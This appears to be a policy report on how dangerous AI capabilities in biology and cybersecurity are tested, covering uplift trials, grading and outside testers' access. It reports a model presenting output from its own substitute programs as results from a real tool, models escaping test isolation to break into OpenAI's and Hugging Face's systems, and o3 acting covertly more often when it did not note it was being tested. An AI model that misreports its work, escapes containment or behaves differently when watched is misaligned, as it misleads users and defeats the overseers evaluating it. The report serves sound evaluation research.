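A test with good questions and an unrestricted model can still give the wrong result if the grader cannot tell a working procedure from a broken one. Experts are scarce and expensive, so testers often use automatic grading. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) checked two automatic grading methods on written procedures in hazardous chemistry.

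One was a keyword rubric, which counts how many technical terms from a prepared list appear in an answer. The other was a comparative method, in which a language model compares the answer with reference answers on each main part of the task. To test them, the researchers had another model plant realistic mistakes in good answers, such as a changed temperature or rearranged steps. The rubric caught 10.5% of the mistakes and the comparative method caught 50.9%.

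The rubric could miss so many because it looked for keywords. An answer about indigo that named all the right ingredients but added them in the wrong order could still get full marks. The keywords came from answers written by a Claude model, so the rubric also favoured answers that resembled those. Published procedures for harmless chemicals, which experts had already checked, contained only about 40% of the keywords in the same kind of rubric, compared with 82% for Claude's answers.

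The researchers then showed human experts 120 pairs of answers and asked which answer in each pair would be more useful for the task. The comparative method agreed with the experts 88% of the time and the rubric 75%. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their choice 72% of the time, so the rubric did hardly better than a measure of length.

Even the comparative method, which agreed with the experts on most pairs, missed about half of the planted mistakes. The answers came from models of very different ability, so the better answer in a pair may often have been obvious. Ranking two answers is also easier than deciding whether either would work, which is the judgement a capability test requires. Kaunismaa and colleagues did not measure how many of the planted mistakes a human expert would have caught.

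For now, a sensible compromise is to have software sort the answers and experts examine those that could change the conclusion. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-6 Astra, one of the model's answers to a biosecurity task was the first ever to get full marks. Experts who reviewed the answer doubted its efficiency and reliability. OpenAI reports that its practical feasibility remains uncertain, so a tester relying on the score alone would have overstated what it knew.

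Cybersecurity has an advantage here, because a tester can run an attack and see whether it works. Experts still have to make sure the target is realistic. OpenAI's specialists watched Astra break into a web browser after 29 hours, then found that the test copy lacked some of the protections in the real product. They asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours.

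In that test, the specialists could check the results and supervise for safety, but OpenAI did not let them suggest ideas or directions because it wanted to know what Astra could do alone. The test therefore did not measure how much help an expert might get from the model by steering it away from dead ends, which is how most researchers work with such systems.

### Expert probing

Developers can also ask experts to choose the tasks, question the model and judge its answers in one exercise. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) calls this subject-matter expert probing. The experts try their own scenarios on a model, often a helpful-only one, and fill in a survey about how useful it was. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which targets the safeguards.

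OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a July 2025 safety report on a model that could browse the web and use software, describes one such exercise. Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version of the model and rated its success on their tasks at about 7.7 out of 10 on average. They judged its knowledge and troubleshooting to be roughly at a specialist's level but found it less reliable at carrying out work with tools.

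The experts also found mistakes that could set a moderately experienced person back by months and thousands of dollars. They thought the model would be most useful to graduate students and researchers from other fields who already had laboratory experience and judgement. A score of 7.7 alone would not have shown how much time and money the failures could waste, or who could work around them.

In separate testing, SecureBio found that when the model could not install a biological design tool, it wrote its own substitute programs and presented their output as results from the real tool. A tester who looked only at the finished answer might have accepted it.

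Expert probing is good for finding problems that nobody thought to put in a benchmark, but it is much weaker as a measurement. Seven people choosing their own tasks will not produce a score comparable across models, and no comparison group worked without the model. The experts were also asked to predict how much the model would help beginners, and specialists can easily forget how much of their own knowledge they use when they follow an answer.

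The experts who probed the helpful-only ChatGPT agent rated its knowledge close to a specialist's, but it scored below the median expert's 42% on ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which is some reason to be careful with their ratings. They may have asked about subjects it knew better, or got better answers by asking follow-up questions. They may also have found fluent answers more convincing than they should have. The exercise cannot show which, because nobody compared the ratings with independently checked answers to the same questions.

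Experts will have more trouble judging models' answers as models improve. By August 2026, Anthropic had reported that Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. On such tasks, an expert may reject a correct answer because it is unfamiliar, or accept a wrong one because they can't spot the error.

Testers can get around this by using questions that an experiment has already answered. For Astra, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory results and asked the model to predict measurements it had not seen. The testers could then score its predictions against the data without an expert judging each one. On a task about how coronaviruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and a helpful-only model scored 0.45, both well below the 0.75 that would have raised concern.

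People still had to decide that 0.75 was the right threshold and that this experiment was a reasonable stand-in for a dangerous skill. OpenAI based the threshold on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and says setting it was difficult.

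## What unrestricted models add for people without training

A beginner can ruin an experiment even with good advice, so a model's exam score is not enough to show how much the model would help someone without training.

In biology, the exam is often the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio designed to measure how well a model can troubleshoot difficult experiments. Each question lists statements, and an answer is correct only if it picks out all the true ones. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities, and Anthropic reports that Claude went from below the experts' score to comfortably above it within a year.

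These scores are worrying because the questions are practical. But specialists wrote the questions in technical language and included relevant details that a beginner might not know to mention.

### How an uplift trial works

To measure what beginners gain, someone has to give them the model and watch them work. Suppose a researcher recruits 200 people who have never made a dye and asks them to make indigo. A random draw gives 100 of them a chatbot and the internet, and the other 100 only the internet. The draw spreads talent and patience roughly evenly between the groups, so a large difference in results probably comes from the chatbot. An assistant who does not know who made which batch checks whether it is blue. If 20 people succeed with the chatbot and 10 without it, the risk ratio is 2:

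risk ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with the internet alone

Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares successes per failure. Here the odds are 20 to 80 with the chatbot and 10 to 90 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25. An odds ratio above 1 is always larger than the matching risk ratio, so anyone who mistakes it for a risk ratio will overstate the effect.

The researcher also has to say in advance which measure will count. Otherwise she could measure colour, yield and speed, and report only the one that favoured the chatbot.

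### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind between June and August 2025. It published the results in February 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main laboratory techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

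Of them, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The paper does not mention removing the models' trained refusals, so access was probably not fully unrestricted. Refusals probably did not matter much, though, because the researchers had chosen harmless materials.

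The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure, which the researchers had chosen in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

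Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. That comparison is less reliable because people chose whether to keep coming, so random assignment no longer guarantees that the groups were alike.

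The models' benefit was more visible in partial progress. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of assembling DNA.

### What nine completions can show

Only nine people finished the central tasks, so comparing the completion rates shows very little. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate.

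The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and had recruited enough people to detect a difference of that size 90% of the time. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the model group. Only five people in the internet group finished, so 13 people in the model group, or 17%, would have had to finish for the difference to be significant on the trial's own test.

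Completion rates were low partly because a participant had to succeed at all three tasks. If a beginner has a 40% chance at each task, and success at one doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing all three is 6.4%. A model that raised each chance to 50% would nearly double that, to 12.5%. But the researchers calculate that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so it would usually have missed an effect of this size.

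The researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in task difficulty and participants' skill. They estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a moderate reduction in the chance of success and more than a doubling. The researchers added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than one planned in advance.

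Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect". This conclusion is fair for beginners using the models of mid-2025. But the interval includes a 2.6-fold increase, which would be hard to call small for a dangerous task.

### Beginners at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), also from February, found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. The researchers came mainly from SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that tests AI models and supplies data for training them. They gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants in the model condition could use several models, with their safeguards on.

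Ten people with little or no scientific background answered the exam questions, alternating between using the models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, typically did one longer coding task each, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. Most of the exam results therefore depend on ten people, who knew when they had a model.

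The paper reports that novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, about three and a half times as high, and most answers were still wrong.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, while experts without AI help scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. This comparison favors the novices, because they had up to 90 minutes per question on these benchmarks, while the experts had 15 to 30.

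The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with models scored 25%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, where novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. But some participants found questions from the exam online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this result is weak evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers.

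The study's most quoted finding about safeguards is that 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting hazardous information. The researchers counted everyone whose written notes gave no sign of difficulty, because they had not asked a specific question about it. They had invited participants to describe unhelpful or frustrating answers, so many people who met refusals would probably have mentioned them, but the absence of a complaint is still weaker evidence than an answer to a direct question.

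The 89.6% figure is also hard to interpret as a share of people. It matches 69 out of 77, but only 57 people took part, so the researchers probably counted some of them more than once. Many of the tasks were multiple-choice exam questions, a format that makes models less likely to refuse. The figure therefore doesn't show how often the same safeguards would stop someone who asked outright for a dangerous procedure.

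### Why the two results differ

The two studies used models of the same generation and compared them with the same alternative, the internet.

| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| **Participants** | 153 | 57 |
| **Time allowed** | 156 hours over eight weeks | Up to 13 hours per task |
| **Safeguards** | Filters off | On |
| **Work** | Laboratory tasks | Exam questions, design and coding |
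| **Risk ratio (95% interval)** | 1.4 (0.74 to 2.62) | About 3.5 (2.4 to 5.3) |

The last figure is the odds ratio of 4.16 converted to a risk ratio, assuming novices without models were right 5% of the time. The intervals overlap slightly, so the true effects could be closer together than the two estimates are.

If safeguards were the main limit on what beginners gained, the laboratory trial should have found the larger effect. It found the smaller one, so other differences between the studies probably mattered more. Safeguards may still make a difference, but neither study can show what removing them adds, because neither gave similar people restricted and unrestricted versions of the same model.

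One difference is that a model can write the whole answer to an exam question but can only advise someone working in a laboratory. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

Zhang and colleagues gave everyone attempting a long virology design task the published paper it was based on. Novices scored 53% with models and 58% without them, and this was the only one of the eight benchmarks on which models did not help. The researchers suspect that models would have helped most with finding the right source, which participants already had.

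Participants' skill at using the models also varied. Everyone in the laboratory trial had four hours of training in using AI models before being randomly assigned to groups. Yet 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph can help a model diagnose a failed experiment, and some hardly used the models. More use might not have helped, since heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

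In the computer-based study, participants who deferred more to the models tended to do better. Most tried to check the models' answers, but a beginner can easily reject a correct answer or choose the wrong one when two models disagree.

The best model answered 49% of the molecular biology questions correctly, but novices with AI help answered only 25% correctly, so testers who judged the model by the novices' results would have underestimated its accuracy.

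### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A common explanation for the laboratory result is that untrained people lack tacit knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumes that people untrained in biology often lack hands-on skill more than factual knowledge. On that view, a model could describe a procedure in full and still be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

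The Active Site results fit this explanation only partly. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard because it depends on sterile technique and a trained eye, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA was much harder, and it begins with a choice people can make entirely at a computer.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined that choice with colleagues from SecureBio and RAND. In the original data, 60 people in the model group requested materials for the DNA task and 56 of them requested the right ones, but only 12 succeeded, so the practical work looked like the main obstacle. The reanalysis found that many of the 56 had requested several alternatives, only some of which were right. According to participants' notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination and method in their last attempt.

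Counting only people with a workable plan, 12 of 29 succeeded (41%), rather than 12 of 56 (21%). Transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Some failures that looked like clumsiness were probably caused by that advice, and a better model could prevent them even if people's manual skills didn't improve.

The 41% success rate may overstate how well everyone else would have done with a workable plan, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more capable in the laboratory. Even with a workable plan, 17 of the 29 failed, so practical skill remained a serious obstacle.

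Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues at SecureBio (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience offers little protection in any case, because the simplest form of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The number of beginners who used the internet to learn to grow cells supports this argument. But only nine beginners finished all three central tasks, which shows that completing a whole procedure is much harder than learning one skill.

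### Planning trials and newer models

Developers have also run their own trials, usually testing planning rather than laboratory work. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, describes one that Anthropic ran. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

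This is closer to unrestricted access than either of the larger studies. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials found notable uplift, which contributed to the company's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually able participants could change the result. The two larger studies also suggest that a model can improve a written plan more easily than a laboratory experiment. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose study of experts and students with GPT-4 was by then about 18 months old.

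Models have improved since these trials. In April 2026, Anthropic reported two uplift trials of Claude Mythos Preview, one on a virology protocol and one on a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of that report, says that protocols by participants using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than those using the newer Opus 4.6, so differences of about one failure between models may be noise.

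The participants in these trials were biologists with PhDs but no expertise in weapons, according to the *CB Threat Models* part of the summary. The results therefore do not show what a beginner would gain. In the second trial, none of the participants produced a plan that the graders considered both credible and much improved by the model.

Mythos Preview also scored 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well over twice the experts' average. Active Site's trial is a reason not to assume that beginners gained as much as the score suggests. But the trial is out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions better. That would help beginners in particular, and the researchers think future trials could find greater uplift.

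The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a repeat of the trial found a larger effect, with models making beginners five times as successful. They estimated that the likelihood would double.

Repeating the trial for every new model would be impractical. It cost $1.9 million, about the same as developing a leading biology benchmark, according to METR's account, written by a researcher who helped run the trial. Time and staff were the bigger obstacles. Four people worked on the trial for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was under way.

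The METR researcher proposes running large trials about every six months and using the results to check what the quicker benchmarks mean. Several models could share one trial, since most of the cost is setup and recruitment. Between trials, companies would release models without knowing exactly how much they help beginners, and tighten the safeguards if a later trial found a problem. The researcher notes that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards after release.

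## What outside testers are given, and the cost of giving more

A laboratory trial with beginners can take more than a year, but an outside tester may have less than a week with a new model before its release. The model's developer sets that deadline, decides whether the tester has to work around refusals, and may have a say in what the tester publishes.

### What testers receive today

By default, OpenAI gives outside testers a model that it intends to release. If a test requires more, OpenAI may provide a helpful-only model or unpublished information. The organisations that tested GPT-5 for dangerous biology and cybersecurity skills used versions with and without safeguards. Several other testers could read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. This reasoning may show that a model is deliberately underperforming.

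Sometimes OpenAI asks outsiders to review its tests rather than repeat them. When it launched gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it fine-tuned the model as a malicious user might, to see how dangerous it could become. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment for such an experiment, so OpenAI spent several weeks showing its methods and results to outside reviewers. It changed the fine-tuning in response to their comments and gave reasons for the recommendations it rejected. Reviewers can catch a bad method this way, but their review is weaker evidence than an independent test because they see only the experiments the company ran.

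Testers also sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay them and says that payment never depends on the results. Under contract excerpts that OpenAI has published, confidential material includes the outputs of any model version that is not publicly available when the tester wants to publish. That wording appears to cover a helpful-only version even after the ordinary product is on sale, so a tester would need written permission to publish the most informative results about capability. Another excerpt lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then the model will be obsolete.

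Under these terms, OpenAI has approved several detailed reports, including METR's and Irregular's on GPT-5, but readers cannot tell what the testers had to leave out. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. This delay is sensible for a jailbreak, which other people could copy, but harder to justify for a dangerous capability, which the company may be unable to fix quickly and other people may need to prepare for.

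Government institutes have received more detail about safeguards than most other testers. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to several versions of their filters. The companies also shared design details, known weaknesses and the scores the filters assigned to requests. In May 2026, AISI announced that it would work with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

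Testers often have less time than they would like. Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before the model's release. It found little deception but was concerned that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests. Finding out whether it did takes further experiments.

Starting earlier helps only up to a point, because the company may still be training the model. The first version of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at such attacks, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network. After publishing those results, AISI received a newer snapshot, which completed both of the institute's simulated networks. Anyone relying on the first result would have underestimated the model, even though AISI had reported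 it correctly.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three standard levels of access for reporting what testers had. Each level combines access to the model, information about it, and time. The "system prompt" in the table is the set of standing instructions a company gives a model before any user's message.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
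| **Model access** | Text in and text out, with helpful-only versions, several snapshots, the chain of thought, and filters that testers can switch off | Adds fine-tuning on the tester's own data, the probability of each possible next token, and the filters' responses | Adds the model's internal activity, fine-tuning towards an objective the tester defines, and direct access to the filters |
| **Information** | Training topics, the system prompt, a list of safeguards with their measured performance, and brief statements about the company's own results | Adds a detailed description of the company's test methods and the settings it runs the model with | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds |
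| **Time** | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| **Suggested use** | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with much greater capability than before | Major advances, when the release decision depends on the tests |

The statements at Level 1 can be very brief. OpenAI, for example, confirmed to METR that its findings did not contradict the company's own. This helps check for gross errors, but METR could not use it to work out why two results differed.

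The token probabilities at Level 2 help a tester find answers that a model gives only rarely. Suppose a chatbot has a 1% chance of naming the right fault in the indigo chemist's procedure on each attempt. A tester who asks 100 times has a 37% chance of never seeing the right answer. If the answer is a single token, the tester could see its 1% probability immediately. A patient attacker who can check answers could make use of a 1% success rate, so the tester needs to know about it.

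More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Token probabilities, for example, save time by reducing the number of answers a tester has to collect. Extra documents, though, are of little use to a tester who has no time to read them. Charnock and colleagues also warn that some problems, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour), may be very hard to find from text alone, even for a tester who has seen all the training data.

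Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign to show that they are meeting their legal duties. The Code requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators and mentions three standards that could meet this requirement: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. They assign one level to each standard, in that order, but add that meeting one of the first two does not guarantee compliance. The Code is more specific about time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and Sonnet 4.5's testers had less than a quarter of that.

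On this reading, even the lowest level includes a helpful-only model, so a company that gives outsiders only its public product falls below the minimum. Charnock and colleagues argue for this indirectly, from a measure in the Code under which outside evaluators get the versions with the fewest safety mitigations once a model is on the market. They infer that evaluators should probably have the same versions before release, since the risks and costs would be similar. This is reasonable, but a company could reply that the measure applies only after release, and the researchers acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation.

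Another weakness is that Charnock and colleagues inferred best practice partly from what companies already provide, so the standard could fall if companies gave testers less. Their state-of-the-art level also combines kinds of access offered by different companies. One had once offered fine-tuning and others had offered control over how the model chooses its words, but these examples do not show that any tester has had everything in that level. Charnock and colleagues nevertheless consider the security risks of Level 2 small and manageable, and so think companies could provide it now.

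### Zero Energy with the safeguards off

AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy illustrates what testers can learn with the safeguards off. Charnock and colleagues include turning safeguards off in Level 1 of their scheme.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the American security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. The network has separate zones for corporate systems, management and research, each with its own account system. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and software monitors individual computers for malicious activity.

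Each model started with an attacker's computer connected to the network but no account on the company's systems. AISI gave it only the objective of gaining administrative control of the research zone. The models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this kind of behaviour on its earlier simulated networks.

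GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline is much shorter than either model's median run.

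A model that succeeds in all 12 runs may still fail sometimes, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. But the result rules out a lucky break, and even at a 78% success rate, $168 an attempt would be cheap for an attacker. The range is now too easy for success rates to rank these two models, so they can be compared only on speed and cost.

Several test conditions made the attack easier than AISI intended or than a real attack might be. A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the company's outward-facing ones, so the test does not show that they could have reached those internal systems from outside. If the older GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same router, the error cannot explain why the newer models succeeded where Sol failed.

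The network had no security team, and neither people nor AI systems responded to suspicious activity. In a real company, staff might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours and disconnected the affected computers. AISI had also switched off one set of Windows protections, which did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

Zero Energy differs from a real company in other ways that could have made the attack harder or easier. It is small and runs entirely on its own premises, while most organisations depend on cloud services to manage accounts. At a real company, an attacker would have to deal with those services but could also deceive employees and exploit neglected old systems. AISI adds that better software tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the models' results. It did not measure how much the models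 would help a human attacker.

The test shows that both models can, without human help, find a way through a well-secured network that contains no planted route. It does not show whether they would succeed against active defenders, how often they would be detected, or what an ordinary customer could do with the safeguards on.

Other tests found limits to what GPT-6 Astra could do. Irregular reports that it solved 63% of the easy challenges on real software and devices, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, but none in the highest category, Elite. The two results are compatible, since a network can have weak points even if its best-protected parts are secure.

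Even with these limits, the test was useful to people outside the AI companies. The NCSC responded by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments. A test with default access might have given the NCSC much less reason to do so.

The test also shows why testers need time. In four days, a tester could complete two typical GPT-6 Astra runs back to back. Running many copies at once would produce more results, but a tester who found a fault like the one in the router would have time to correct it and start again only once.

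### Leaks, misuse and tests that reach real systems

Access to a model's internals can give away trade secrets. Even token probabilities have let researchers work out details of a model's design, such as the width of its internal layers. Charnock and colleagues cite research suggesting that deeper access could help a tester reconstruct parts of a model, or even its weights. A leaked report on a filter's weaknesses would also help attackers.

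Testers may also be a risk. A malicious tester could use a helpful-only model to prepare a cyberattack, and an honest one who works for several companies could accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by testers are unlikely, but they expect supervising outside testing to take staff time that companies may not have.

These risks come mainly from people, but in 2026 the models themselves also caused incidents during tests. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations that summer. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords or other credentials. This is also a reason not to assume that every real network is harder to enter than Zero Energy.

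Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, writes that the incidents involving those three companies reportedly had one outside testing firm in common. A firm that works for several developers gains experience and can compare their models, but a mistake in its procedures can affect several of them at once.

Tests can still be dangerous when they are kept inside the company. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes an incident during the company's own cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, and the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of its research infrastructure. They also broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had instructed them to attack it.

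OpenAI's own staff were running the tests, so the incident is a strong argument for better containment but a weak one for excluding outsiders. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion, and in the same document it calls for stronger monitoring, security and incident response while continuing to support independent assessments and evaluations by public institutions before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, includes containing models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) during research, closely monitoring their use inside the company, and disclosing incidents.

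Cyber tests carry more of this risk than most biology tests. A model that answers a virologist's questions produces text, which is hazardous only if someone uses it or lets it leak. A model in a cyber test often has tools and a network connection, and its task is to get past barriers. The router fault in Zero Energy gave the models an unintended route inside a simulation. A similar mistake in the barrier around a simulation could expose real computers.

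### Making deeper access safer

Under Casper and colleagues' compromise, testers run experiments through an interface but cannot copy the weights, which removes part of the security risk. For more sensitive work, testers can visit the company's offices. Charnock and colleagues also suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each person needs, and logs of everything testers do.

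Some of these protections conflict with the testers' own needs. OpenAI offers to retain no data where testers require it, which can help protect secret test questions. But a company that keeps no record of a tester's prompts cannot later check them for misuse. Someone independent of both sides could hold the logs, though the tester would then have to trust that person with the questions.

Secure enclaves, isolated computing systems designed to protect data while a program uses it, might eventually let a company and a tester work together without revealing their secrets to each other. The technology still has to become more efficient at large computations, and some versions require everyone to be online at the same time.

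To save staff time, companies could adopt a common standard for outside evaluations instead of negotiating each one separately, and appoint one person to coordinate the work. Charnock and colleagues take many of their proposals from other industries, where companies already manage confidential inspections. That experience is relevant to document security and conflicts of interest, but less so to containment, because an AI model, unlike financial records, might try to break into other systems while it is being tested.

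### The case for access to a model's internals

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs. Much of the evidence for this comes from open-weight models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no trial in which outsiders had full access to a closed model's internals.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) makes a newer argument, based on models' ability to recognise tests. If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is a poor guide to how it will behave in ordinary use. More tests of the same kind may just give it more chances to recognise them.

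Apollo demonstrated the effect in an experiment with OpenAI's o3. When the researchers removed remarks about being tested from the model's written reasoning, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary access would not have been enough, because the researchers had to edit the reasoning as well as read it.

A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview with probes, which look for particular patterns in a model's internal activity, and found signs of unspoken test recognition 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for recognition that the model put into words. Another method, which translates internal activity into text, later showed unspoken signs 16% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the relevant patterns in Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6,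 certain kinds of misbehaviour increased somewhat.

Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume that models always recognise tests, and that this materially affects any test limited to inputs and outputs. These figures show only that it sometimes affects behaviour. Apollo is also concerned mainly with loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, so its evidence is about what models tend to do. A dangerous-capability evaluation also has to measure what they can do for people who use them.

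For that second question, a helpful-only model and permission to fine-tune it would usually be more useful than access to its internals. The internals become important if a model might be sandbagging in a way that further training does not correct, but even then they may not be enough. In the auditing game run by Taylor and colleagues, the second team examined the models' internal activity and still misjudged most of them.

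Apollo nevertheless wants access to internal activity to become part of the state of the art under the EU Code, along with raw chains of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. Charnock and colleagues had placed full access to internal activity one level above the state of the art, among the more innovative methods, partly because no outsider had yet tried it on a closed model. If regulators wait for companies to offer this access before calling it the state of the art, companies will have little reason to be the first to offer it.

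Apollo's most practical proposal is parity between inside and outside testers. If a company's own evaluators suppress a model's ability to recognize tests, outsiders should be able to do the same through an interface, unless the company can show that they don't need to or that another method works equally well. The company has already built the tool and judged it useful, which answers some of the objections about cost. But parity would not help with problems the company has never looked for, so outsiders would still need the freedom to use their own methods.

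Outside testers would also need more time. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators usually take longer to make use of deeper access, and a team that has access to a model's internal activity for less than a week may spend most of that time building the tools to read it.

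## The limits of testing models that anyone can use

Most researchers who study dangerous capabilities have no agreement with the model's developer. They can publish without anyone's approval, but they can test a hosted model (one that runs on the company's computers) only after it goes on sale, and usually only with default access. Like everyone else, they get every kind of access to an open-weight model.

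### Research from an ordinary account

A researcher testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous help has to send it requests that the company's terms of use may forbid. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) found that AI companies often professed support for independent research without stating which tests would break their rules. Many researchers were wary of testing OpenAI's models, although the company often did not enforce its policy. A ban can end more than one study, because a researcher's other projects may depend on the same account. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the same work, describes researchers' choice between waiting for an access programme that may not respond and risking their accounts.

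The risk of being banned affects which models people study. Longpre and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could test a downloaded copy without fear of a ban. The public evidence may therefore cover the most capable models less well than the ones that are easiest to test.

A hosted model can also change during a study. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately broad biology filter that it still had to refine, so someone who sent the same question twice, months apart, could have received answers from two different models. If a second researcher fails to reproduce a result, neither researcher can tell whether the first test was wrong or the product has changed.

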